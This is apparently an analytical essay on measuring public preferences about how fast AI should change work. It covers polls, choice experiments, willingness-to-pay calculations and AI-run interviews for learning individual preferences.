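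In January 2024 the polling firm Verasight gave people a seven-point scale, along with an argument for speeding up AI development (better lives and richer economies) and one for slowing it down (safety risks and disruption to workers' livelihoods). Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up, and 29% chose the midpoint. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but the 30-point difference from Harris's result is much bigger than any difference in the table.

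Verasight put two reasons for slowing into one question, so we can't tell which one people agreed with. Some people have both reasons. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to driverless trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe out humanity. Ten years' notice would help him prepare for driverless trucks, but it would not reduce the danger the film depicts.

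Some people who say "too fast" simply dislike where AI is heading, but we can use polls to calculate the minimum share who object to the speed without expecting a bad outcome. In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 40% expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative. Even if everyone in that 40% also said "too quickly", another 23% must have said so without expecting a negative effect. In YouGov's early May poll, 71% said "too fast" and 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, so the same subtraction gives 20%. At least a fifth of American adults therefore object to the speed without being pessimistic about the result. Not all of them have a pacing preference in the strict sense, because many expected a mixture of good and bad or weren't sure what to expect.

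People who think AI is moving too fast may still not want the government to slow it down. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American survey with separate questions about slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Support for both measures was more likely among people who trusted the government more and less likely among those who trusted AI companies. Answers to "should the government slow AI down?" therefore partly reflect what people think of the government.

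### Slower change or compensation

A direct question about slowing down got almost the opposite result in Spain. For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,100 working-age people online in late 2018. They told respondents that some people want the government to "accelerate the pace at which new technologies are incorporated in workplaces", while others want it to "slow down the pace of adoption of new technologies", and asked for their own view. Among those who got this question without any lead-in, 66% wanted to accelerate, 29% wanted neither, and fewer than 5% wanted to slow down.

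This is probably weak evidence about differences between Spaniards and Americans. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT came out, and respondents could have taken "new technologies" at work to mean something like a better spreadsheet. Its questions were also about deployment at work and what the government should do.

A randomly chosen third of the sample first answered questions about how technological change at work would affect their own job prospects. Just over half expected the effects to be positive and 19% expected them to be negative. The most worried people scored 28 percentage points higher than the least worried on support for slowing down. The scale had five options, from "accelerate a lot" to "slow down a lot", so this gap is slightly more than one step, about the difference between "somewhat accelerate" and "neither". Many worried people may therefore still not have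 wanted the government to slow anything down.

Gallego and colleagues asked everyone about raising taxes to fund higher unemployment benefits and about raising them to fund public services and social benefits in general. Average support was 6.1 out of 10 for the first and 5.1 for the second. Worried people did not support either form of compensation more than others did. Their estimated support was slightly lower, but the differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

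The lead-in questions also served as an experiment, because other people were instead asked about trade or the environment, or got no lead-in questions. Gallego and colleagues used a statistical model to predict who would be pessimistic about technology. Thinking about technology at work made those people more likely to support slowing it down, but no more likely to support benefits or services. It had no such effect on people predicted to be optimistic. Gallego and colleagues conclude that workers who feel threatened would rather prevent the change than receive money for it.

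But the comparison isn't quite fair, because both questions about compensation mention higher taxes, while the question about slowing down mentions no downside. Some worried workers may have preferred slower change because it seemed to have none. Gallego and colleagues suggest that dislike of taxes may play a part, as many of the workers at risk have middle incomes.

The policies people support also depend on what worries them. *Unpacking Technological Risks* (Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego), which also uses Spanish data, separates the fear of losing one's job to a machine from "technostress", the strain of working with new technology, and from general unease. People who feared for their jobs were slightly more likely to support some kinds of redistribution. People with technostress or general unease were more likely to want restrictions on technology, but not more likely to want redistribution.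 This makes sense, because unemployment benefits don't help someone who keeps their job but finds the new software exhausting. However, an earlier version of this work, *Workers support for policies to address digitalization-related risks* (Bicchi, Gallego and Kuo, 2023), found little evidence that technological risks affected support for compensation or retraining.

Lee (2024), in *Luddite or technophile?*, found that worried people in Britain and Sweden wanted both restrictions on automation and compensation for lost jobs, especially in Britain, where workers have less protection. Some people may therefore ask for slower change because they don't trust the safety net, in which case a better one would reduce that demand. Lee also found that people were more willing to accelerate change when they thought the benefits were widely shared. But this was mainly true of those whose jobs were already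 fairly safe, so a promise to share the gains may not reassure the people with the most to lose.

If researchers also offer training as an option, people may prefer it to both slowing down and compensation. In an experiment about industrial robots in China, Fan, Ning and He (2024), in *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?*, found that people preferred training programmes to a tax on robots, a limit on their number, or unemployment benefits. People were also more willing to support government intervention when the workplace was dangerous, which Fan and colleagues put down to a feeling that these workers deserve protection. Busemeyer and Tober (2023), in *Dealing with Technological Change*, argue however that people who see a high risk of losing their job prefer unemployment benefits to retraining, because they want money immediately. We can infer little from either result about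 how training would have done in Gallego and colleagues' survey, which didn't offer it.

Support for social spending can also rise without an increase in fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of the 1,041 working-age British adults in their study try generative AI. Those who tried it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Politicians, however, seldom propose compensation. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) found that compensation made up 2.3% of the responses to AI's effects on work mentioned in 33 parliaments, while regulation and restriction made up 21.8%.

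### How stable and how strong these views are

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how easily a short text can change what people want. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a speech by an invented politician and others read nothing. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. A balanced speech combined elements of both. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing. Battiston and colleagues then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

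Among people who read no speech, 64% said yes. The pessimistic speech raised support by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effect of the pessimistic speech ranged from 10.8 points in Italy to 2.7 in Germany, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The pessimistic speech affected concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic speech mainly affected pessimists, so neither speech simply hardened existing views.

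When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between those who had read different speeches. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had some 750 people, enough for a good chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect but not one half as large. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also given people other things to think about.

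Reading a speech closely is a much stronger influence than a change of wording, and this speech changed the answers of a net one person in fifteen or so. Most people's views on intervention evidently don't depend on the last thing they read. Even so, a pollster who asks about job losses just before asking about the pace of change could add several points to the result.

The steady majorities in the American polls are weaker evidence of stable views than they seem. Each pollster questioned a different sample, and a majority can stay the same size while many people change their minds in opposite directions.

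Battiston and colleagues also tested how strongly people felt by offering them three petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only 320 people, or about 3%, did. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention but didn't make people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced speeches made them about 3 percentage points less willing. Of those who signed, 52% chose the petition for a balanced approach, 36% the one for protecting workers and 12% the one for promoting technology.

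The share of people who care could be higher than 3%. The polling company didn't allow a link next to the question, so people had to wait until the end of the survey and then go to another website. A person can also care a great deal and still think that one more signature won't change anything, and none of the petitions asked for slower change. The result does show that saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing, so a yes is poor evidence of what they would do or give up.

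### Better questions

Pollsters could avoid many of these problems with questions like the following.

1. "Are employers in your area starting to use AI too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, or are you not sure?" Pollsters should ask the same about AI companies building more capable systems, but as a separate question, because people may object to one and not the other. Including "not sure" means that people without an opinion don't have to make one up.

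2. "Suppose AI will change the same jobs in the end, whatever happens. Would you rather the change took 5, 10 or 20 years, or don't you mind?" This keeps the outcome fixed and gives a transition length, which a planner can use, unlike the word "slower". Half the sample should imagine already doing one of these jobs and the other half being about to start work, because fast change can affect them very differently.

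3. "What is your main reason?" People should answer in their own words before they see a list, which could include time to prepare, too many people looking for work at once, broken promises, wanting a say, attachment to the job, and safety. Each of these calls for a different rule.

4. "Which would you choose: a 20-year change with slower growth in incomes, a 5-year change with higher taxes to support people who lose their jobs, or a 5-year change with the same taxes spent on retraining?" In the Spanish survey only compensation had a cost, and here every option has one. Finding out how much people would pay takes a choice experiment, in which researchers vary the amounts.

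5. "Would you vote against a candidate you otherwise liked because you disagreed about this?" This helps to separate strong views from weak ones. People may exaggerate here too, so pollsters should also offer some of them a real petition about the speed of change, with the link right next to the question.

6. The question about 5, 10 or 20 years again, to the same people, two months later. If someone says 20 years in March and 5 in May, and nothing in their life has changed, it would be a mistake to build a rule on either answer.

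## Measuring what people would give up for slower change

Someone who prefers a 20-year transition to a 5-year one might give up a tenth of their income to get it, or nothing at all. The exchange rate between speed and income is how much income a person would give up for each extra year of transition. Few people could name a figure if a pollster asked. In a choice experiment, they only have to choose between described options, and researchers calculate the exchange rate from their choices. Political scientists usually call this a conjoint experiment. The method began in econometrics and marketing science (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*), and researchers in many fields now use it.

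### Building the options

The designer starts by choosing features that might matter to people. For pace, these could be the transition length, the change in people's incomes, the number of layoffs, and the help for displaced workers. Each feature needs a few levels, such as 5, 10, 20 and 30 years for the transition length. Levels should be numbers wherever possible. The experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, described hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. If it had only called some systems "more accurate", researchers couldn't have calculated how many extra errors people would accept in return for something else.

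Four features with four levels each make 256 possible options and 32,640 possible pairs, far more than anyone could judge. Researchers either draw pairs at random for each person or use a fractional-factorial design, a small selection of options that lets them separate the effects of the features. *Public Preferences for Exit Strategies From COVID-19 Lockdown in Germany* (Krauth, Oedingen and colleagues, 2021) needed only 16 sets of options to study six features of a plan for lifting restrictions. The features must vary independently. If every slow option also came with a lower income, researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the speed or the income.

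Respondents then see one pair at a time and pick the option they prefer. The researchers use a few thousand of these choices to estimate a weight for each feature.

### From choices to an exchange rate

The usual way to estimate the weights is the random utility model. It treats the utility of each option as the sum of a part that depends on the listed features, V, and a random part that covers everything else, such as a respondent's mood or a cousin who has just lost a job:

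U = V + ε

People choose the option with the higher U. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option B over option A is given by the logit formula:

P(B) = exp(V_B) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

As an invented example, suppose V is 0.10 for each percentage point of income gain plus 0.04 for each year of transition. Option A is a 5-year transition with a 10% gain, and option B is a 15-year transition with an 8% gain.

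V_A = 0.10 × 10 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.2

V_B = 0.10 × 8 + 0.04 × 15 = 1.4

P(B) = exp(1.4) / (exp(1.2) + exp(1.4)) ≈ 0.55

About 55% of people choose B. The exchange rate between time and income is the weight on a year divided by the weight on a point of income. That is 0.04 / 0.10, so each extra year of transition is worth 0.4 points of income. B's ten extra years are therefore worth 4 points, and choosing B means giving up only 2.

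Researchers observe the choices, not the weights, so they have to do this backwards. If 55% choose B, the utilities must differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. One pair isn't enough to find the weights, since many combinations would produce that difference. Suppose the researchers then lower B's income gain from 8% to 6%, and people split evenly. Ten years must then be worth the same as 4 points of income. Taking away 2 points lowered B's utility by 0.2, so each point is worth 0.10, and each year 0.04. Real answers don't fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

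The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people answer. If respondents were less attentive and both weights were half as large, B's share would fall to about 52%, but a year would still be worth 0.4 points. The exchange rate is therefore more useful than the percentage who chose the slower option.

### The value of a further year

A fixed weight of 0.04 per year implies that people would give up 40 points of income to stretch a transition from 5 years to 105. Hardly anyone would, since few would live to see the end of it. The earlier example of three million jobs gives another reason for the value of each added year to shrink. Stretching the transition from 5 years to 10 lowers yearly dismissals by 3% of the workforce, while stretching it from 10 years to 20 lowers them by only another 1.5%. Beyond 40 years, retirements cover all the job losses, so slowing down further prevents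 no dismissals.

A simple way to allow for this is to replace the number of years with its logarithm:

V = 0.10 × income gain + 0.364 × ln(years)

Moving from 5 to 15 years is still worth 4 points of income, but the sixth year alone is worth 0.66 points, the sixteenth 0.23 and the twenty-sixth 0.14. The logarithm also implies that people always want more time, but some may dislike a 30-year transition because it would leave them uncertain for most of their careers. With enough respondents, researchers can estimate a separate weight for each transition length instead of assuming a curve.

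There may also be a speed so high that no gain makes up for it. The formulas above can't represent such a threshold, because in them a large enough income gain makes up for anything. To test for one, researchers could ask people to choose between a 20-year transition with no income gain and a 2-year transition with a gain of 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%. If everyone is willing to trade, the share choosing the fast option should keep climbing towards 100% as the gain grows. If it reaches 70% at a gain of 40% and is still 70% at 80%, then 30% of people may have a threshold. Repeating the test with 5- and 10-year transitions would show roughly where that threshold is.

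A levelling-off does not prove that some people would refuse any gain. Some may not believe in an 80% gain, others may not be reading the options, and a person who turns down 80% might accept 200%. Researchers can conclude only that nothing they offered was enough.

### What the options need to spell out

If a survey describes two transitions only by how many years they take, someone who picks the slower one may want fewer layoffs, the same layoffs spread out, or both, since slower transitions usually displace fewer people. Designers can distinguish these preferences by listing total layoffs as a separate feature. Respondents may find it odd that a 5-year and a 20-year transition would eliminate the same number of jobs, so the survey should explain why speed would still matter. One possible explanation comes from a model in *Too Fast to Adjust*, in which total displacement is the same at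 every speed, but retraining programmes have limited places, so faster adoption makes more people give up on work permanently.

A planner who cannot hold layoffs constant has to add the two effects. Suppose people would give up 0.3 points of income for each extra year with layoffs unchanged, and another 0.1 points to prevent 75,000 layoffs. In the three-million-job example, each extra year prevents 75,000 layoffs, so people would give up 0.4 points in total for each year.

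The options should also state what compensation displaced workers would get, and vary it, to show how much less people would give up for a year's delay if the safety net were better. An experiment reported in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) gives some reason to expect an effect. The prospect of financial incentives improved workers' views of automation, while the prospect of more say over new technology had no significant effect. Amazon paid for the survey, though the researchers designed it themselves. The experiment measured attitudes to automation in general, not how much delay people would trade for money.

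Whose job is at stake also matters. Dong, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, worked on a study of 3,249 people in the US and UK about using AI to speed up decisions on welfare benefits. The public generally tolerated a modest loss of accuracy for speed. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were. "Speed" here means a quicker decision on a claim, but people with secure jobs could easily make the same mistake about those facing layoffs. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, from a Shanghai university newsletter, describes an American survey that didn't ask people how they would feel about AI taking over their own occupation. An experiment on pace should tell a random half of respondents that their own job would be affected, and the other half that it wouldn't.

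Finally, researchers need to specify how certain the gains are. If respondents assume that any promised income gain will turn out half as big, each promised point counts for half as much in their choices, and a year appears to be worth 0.8 points instead of 0.4. Researchers would then conclude that people value slowness twice as much as they do. Making the odds a feature, for example "a 50% chance of a 16% gain, otherwise none", reduces the problem. So does asking people afterwards how much of the gain they expected to see.

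### How far existing experiments vary speed

No published choice experiment on AI appears to have varied the length of the transition and measured what people would give up to change it. Existing experiments measure related preferences, and some of their results are useful for designing an experiment that does this.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, let either governments or technology firms make the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly four times the gap for either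 who makes the rules or where they apply.

The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety when the two proposals had different aims, because in about 43% of pairs the aims were the same and couldn't affect the choice. For the overall gap to be 12 points, people must have chosen safety in about 60% of the remaining pairs. The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish from zero. It was about the same for the workplace as for warfare.

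None of this shows how much innovation people would give up for a given amount of safety, because the proposals didn't specify amounts of either. The Harris poll for Axios had the same weakness, since it mentioned later breakthroughs but not how much later. Wanting safety also differs from wanting slower change. Someone might want strict safety rules and still hope employers adopt safe AI as quickly as possible.

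*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) asked more directly about jobs. In 2019, 932 people in five countries each saw five pairs of algorithms and chose one from each pair to ban. The algorithms differed in seven features, including the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs and whether new jobs would appear elsewhere. The table shows, in percentage points, how three of these features changed the chance that people would choose to ban an algorithm.

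| Country | High risk to own job | New jobs created | Data collected without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 |
| UK | +11 | −14 | +14 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 |
| India | +7 (for a "somewhat high" risk) | −7 | +8 |

In respondents' choices, new jobs for society roughly offset a high risk to their own job, which is surprising if people care mainly about themselves. But the samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and the Indian sample was mostly educated young men in cities. Respondents also had to ban one algorithm in every pair, so the results don't show how many wanted to ban any at all. They weren't told how quickly an algorithm would eliminate jobs.

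In March 2022, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US how fair it was for a manufacturer to bring in a new labour-saving technology (*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, 2024). Some read only about lost jobs and lower wages. Others read that some jobs would be lost, new ones would appear and prices might fall. The largest group saw the size of both the losses and the gains, in four tables with exact numbers for jobs, wages and prices. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fairness rating was 3.23 with losses only, 3.68 with vague gains and losses, and 3.37 with numbers.

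Seeing the numbers probably lowered people's fairness ratings because they had imagined something better. In the average table, the firm ended up with 33 fewer jobs out of 400, and its remaining low-skilled workers took a 25% pay cut. A survey on pace could likewise make fast change look too attractive if it listed "higher incomes" without a figure. People reacted most to prices, with the average fairness rating rising from 3.19 when prices stayed the same to 3.52 when they halved. An experiment on pace may therefore need to include cheaper goods as well as income among the benefits. Magistro and colleagues didn't vary how quickly the firm would make the change.

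Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or one in which powerful AI would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Earlier dates generally did not increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income. The experiment tested postponing the change, not slowing it down. As ScienceBlog notes, it also didn't test how trade-offs between economic gains and job losses might affect people's views, so the study doesn't show what people would give up for more time.

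The closest thing to an experiment that puts a price on speed is a study of coal. In 2019 a German government commission proposed to end coal power by 2038. Rinscheid and Wüstenhagen (2019), in *Germany's decision to phase out coal by 2038*, had voters judge plans with different end dates, costs and effects on jobs. The sample was 2,161 voters, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German voters would prefer coal phase-out earlier than 2038*. Voters preferred to end coal by 2025, as long as the additional cost to society was no more than €8.5 billion. *German voters would prefer a more ambitious timeline to phase out coal* (2019) adds that each extra €10 a year in household costs reduced support by about seven percentage points. People in the mining regions were less enthusiastic about speed, but those in the Rhineland still rated 2025 best and those in Lusatia 2030, according to the University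 of St. Gallen's *Majority would support an earlier phase out of coal*.

These voters were willing to pay for a faster transition, so it isn't safe to assume that people always want slower change. But a later end date for coal also means more carbon dioxide, so they may have wanted lower emissions rather than speed itself. Similarly, if slower AI change means fewer layoffs, people may choose it for that reason. An AI experiment could copy the coal design, replacing the end date with the length of the transition and including total layoffs as a separate feature.

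### Paying for slowness or being paid for speed

Researchers can use either of the two transitions as the starting point. If they start with the 5-year transition, they can ask how much income people would give up to have 15 years instead, which is their willingness to pay for slowness. If they start with the 15-year transition, they can ask how much extra income people would want in exchange for accepting 5 years, which is their willingness to accept payment for speed. In the invented example, both amounts are 4 points of income because the formula weights gains and losses equally.

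Real people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Magistro and colleagues found a hint of this with automation: wage cuts made a firm's decision seem less fair, while wage increases made no difference. Suppose that losing a year or a point of income counts twice as much as gaining one. People would then pay only 2 points of income for the ten extra years, because the income counts as a loss, but would demand 8 points to give those years up.

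If the slower transition would cost the average person 5 points of income, it is worth it when employers would otherwise have to pay people to accept faster change, but not when people have to pay for slower change themselves. The larger the gap between what people would pay for slower change and what they would accept for faster change, the more often the decision depends on whether employers have a right to speed up change without paying people.

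Statistics can't settle whether to ask people what they would pay for slower change or what they would accept to give it up. The insurer's 57-year-old employee had good reason to count on his job, so asking what he would accept for losing it seems fairer than asking what he would pay to keep it. The new recruits have a weaker claim. Income matters too, because people can't pay more than they have. A cleaner with no savings might offer almost nothing for a slower transition even if a fast one would ruin her, but her lack of money doesn't limit how much compensation she could ask for.

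A sensible survey would give each starting point to a random half of the sample and publish both figures. Slowing down is worth it from either starting point if it costs less than people would pay for it, and from neither if it costs more than they would accept as compensation for faster change. If the cost falls between the two figures, somebody has to decide whether people are entitled to the slower path.

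### Answers that cost nothing

Choosing the slower option in a survey doesn't reduce anyone's income, so people tend to overstate what they would pay, which is called hypothetical bias. In the earlier petition experiment, most of the people who said they would sign did not, though signing would have taken only a little time. In a choice experiment, the bias makes the weight on income too small. If a point of income would count for 0.16 in a real decision but people treat it as 0.10 in the survey, a year appears to be worth 0.4 points instead of 0.25.

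The simplest remedy is a cheap-talk script, a short text shown before the questions. It warns people that respondents often exaggerate what they would pay, and asks them to think about what they would have to go without. Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are after each choice, and to check whether the exchange rate falls when the analysis includes only confident answers. In a more elaborate method, the Bayesian truth serum, people also predict how others will answer, and they earn a bonus for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, telling the truth is the best way to earn the bonus.

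Better still, the insurer could give its claims staff a real choice between leaving in one year with £30,000 and leaving in three years with £10,000. Their choices would show what a later date is worth to people who are losing their jobs, but not what they would pay for a slower transition across the whole country, which no employer can offer.

### People who refuse to trade

Some respondents always choose the slowest option, however much income the others offer. Suppose a fifth of the sample do this and everyone else has the weights from the invented example. In the two pairs used earlier, B's share rises from 55% to 64% and from 50% to 60%. Estimating from these new shares gives a value of about 0.88 points of income per year, more than double the true rate for respondents who trade income against speed. The estimate is also wrong for those who always choose the slowest option, since they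 would turn down any amount in the survey.

How researchers should handle respondents who refuse to trade depends on why they refuse. Some may have a threshold, which offering larger gains can help reveal. Others may object to the question itself because they think nobody should have to give something up for protection from a change they never agreed to. Researchers can ask respondents for their reasons and let them reject both options. Removing these respondents from the data would be a mistake, because they may be the people who most want a say.

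Others refuse because they aren't reading. An easy check is to include a pair in which one option is better in every respect, such as the same transition with fewer layoffs and a higher income. Only 61% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents passed a demanding attention question. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so the inattentive respondents seem to have added noise but not bias. Respondents who always tick the slower option without reading would distort the results more, because their answers look the same as a strong preference for slower change.

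Researchers can also use latent class analysis, which sorts people by their choices into groups with different weights. Carroll and colleagues used it in a choice experiment with 829 people in four countries about ethical principles for AI systems. The largest of their four groups, 47% of the sample, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The average for the whole sample would have hidden this. In the invented example, the same technique should find one group that values a year at 0.4 points of income and another, a fifth of the sample, that would not give up a year for any amount of income offered.

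## How an AI could learn these preferences from interviews and behaviour

A choice experiment needs thousands of answers because it estimates weights for a whole population. An AI system that plans the insurer's rollout would have to learn the preferences of 400 individual people, and few of them would sit through a hundred questions each. It can ask far fewer if it chooses each question based on the answers so far, which researchers call adaptive elicitation.

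### Choosing the next question

The system starts with a probability for each tolerance a person might have. It calculates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, asks the best one, and updates the probabilities. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p·log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each possibility. Entropy is 0 when the system is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. The expected gain from a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

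Suppose the shortest transition a claims handler would accept is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20 years, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. The system can pick one of these lengths and ask whether she would accept it. People sometimes misread questions or answer carelessly, so her answers match her real tolerance only 90% of the time.

Asking about 20 years would gain no information, because she would probably say yes whatever her limit is. Asking about either 5 or 10 years would gain 0.48 bits, so the system picks between them at random and asks about 10. She says yes. The chance of that answer was 90% if her limit is 5 or 10 years, and 10% if it is 20. The system multiplies the starting probability of each limit by the chance of a yes under that limit, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

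In the second round, asking about 5 years would gain 0.53 bits, because it separates the two limits that are still likely, while repeating the 10-year question would gain only 0.12. She answers no to the 5-year question.

| Shortest acceptable transition | At the start | After "yes" to 10 years | After "no" to 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| 10 years | 33% | 47% | 82% |
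| 20 years | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| Entropy | 1.58 bits | 1.24 bits | 0.87 bits |

A third question would gain at most 0.19 bits, less than half as much as the first, so the system might reasonably stop. But the 82% is reliable only if the assumptions hold. Someone whose real limit is 40 years would be classified as "20 years", the longest option on the list. The calculation also assumes that her mistakes are unrelated. If she thought "transition" meant her notice period, both answers would be wrong for the same reason, and the system would still assign 82% probability to its conclusion.

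A question whose answer is hard to predict may still be of little use. The system may have no idea whether someone would rather leave in spring or autumn, but knowing wouldn't help it predict anything else. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes choosing the question with the least predictable answer from choosing by information gain, which favours questions whose answers also help predict the person's other preferences. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies information gain to language models that question users, without retraining the models.

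A few well-chosen questions can replace a long questionnaire if people's answers to different questions are closely related. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. After asking about 8 of 131 possible questions, its system achieved 94% of the improvement in prediction that it got from a person's full set of answers. On another survey, about science, medicine, risk and general beliefs about the world, it achieved 62.5% of the improvement after asking a quarter of the questions. The system had learned from thousands of completed questionnaires which answers go together. Nobody has a comparable collection of answers about the pace of change, so the first interviews on that subject would probably have to be longer.

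### Interviews run by a language model

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested generative active task elicitation, a method in which a language model writes its own questions instead of using a fixed list. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants.

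The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, though many of the differences were small enough to be chance. People found answering questions no more tiring than writing. Interviews can help partly because people describe their own preferences badly. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Concrete cases might expose similar gaps in an interview about the pace of change. Someone who insists that AI should take at least ten years to replace workers in any job might accept two years for a job that damages their lungs.

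AI interviewers can also get people to write more. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert human. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more. An expert interviewer might have done better than the humans in this study.

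*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a long interview reveals about a person. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each interview to predict how that person had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey.

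| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the well-known 85% figure from an earlier version of this work meant 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, not 85% of all answers. A shorter interview might do almost as well, since accuracy was still 67.1% after Park and colleagues deleted four-fifths of each transcript.

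The same people also played five economic games for real money. The interviews didn't improve the model's predictions of their choices, which were no better than guessing the average choice. An interviewer could therefore learn a lot about what someone would say about a 10-year transition and still not know how much income they would give up for one.

Anthropic first tested a version of its Claude model as an interviewer on 1,250 professionals, then in December 2025 invited everyone with a Claude account to take part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did, and that 22.3% raised worries about jobs or the economy. That percentage isn't comparable with a poll result, because people raised these worries in their own words instead of ticking a box. All participants were also active Claude users, so the people most opposed to AI were probably missing.

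### Leading questions and interested parties

Anthropic's interviewer asked about people's hopes first and their concerns second, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made them dwell on the positives. Question order could matter just as much when asking people how fast AI should change society. In the Spanish survey, a few earlier questions about technology at work made pessimistic people more likely to want it slowed down.

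A language model makes this harder to control because it writes follow-up questions as it goes, so each person gets a different interview. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) finds in simulations that models tend to seek different information, which shapes what they learn. One model might ask the nursing student mostly about her savings and conclude that she needs money, while another asks about her managers and concludes that she wants a say. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists other risks, including shallow follow-ups, misunderstood answers and summaries that omit relevant details.

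Li and colleagues checked whether the questioning had changed people's preferences. They compared the later judgements of people the model had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no difference. But with only 20 to 30 people per method in each domain, they could easily have missed a modest shift. Questions may also sway people more about the future of their jobs, where they have less experience to go on, than about which articles they like.

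The developer's own interest in the answer is another problem. AI companies earn more when people adopt their products quickly, but Anthropic's chief executive has campaigned for slower progress in capabilities, so the company could have reasons to want the public to favour either faster or slower change. Claude conducted the 80,508 interviews, sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, and the findings inform how Anthropic builds Claude. Nothing suggests that the company slanted the results, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so most would have little reason to accept a company's own figure for how fast the public wants AI to change society.

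An independent body could write and publish the interview script, then randomly assign people to be interviewed by a human or by a model from one of several developers. If the average tolerance was 8 years in interviews by one developer's model and 14 in interviews by another's, with enough people in each group to rule out chance, the interviewer would be affecting the result. People should also get to correct the summary of their interview before anyone uses it.

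### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the rewards and the system searches for the actions that earn the most. The inverse version starts with the actions and searches for rewards that would make them sensible.

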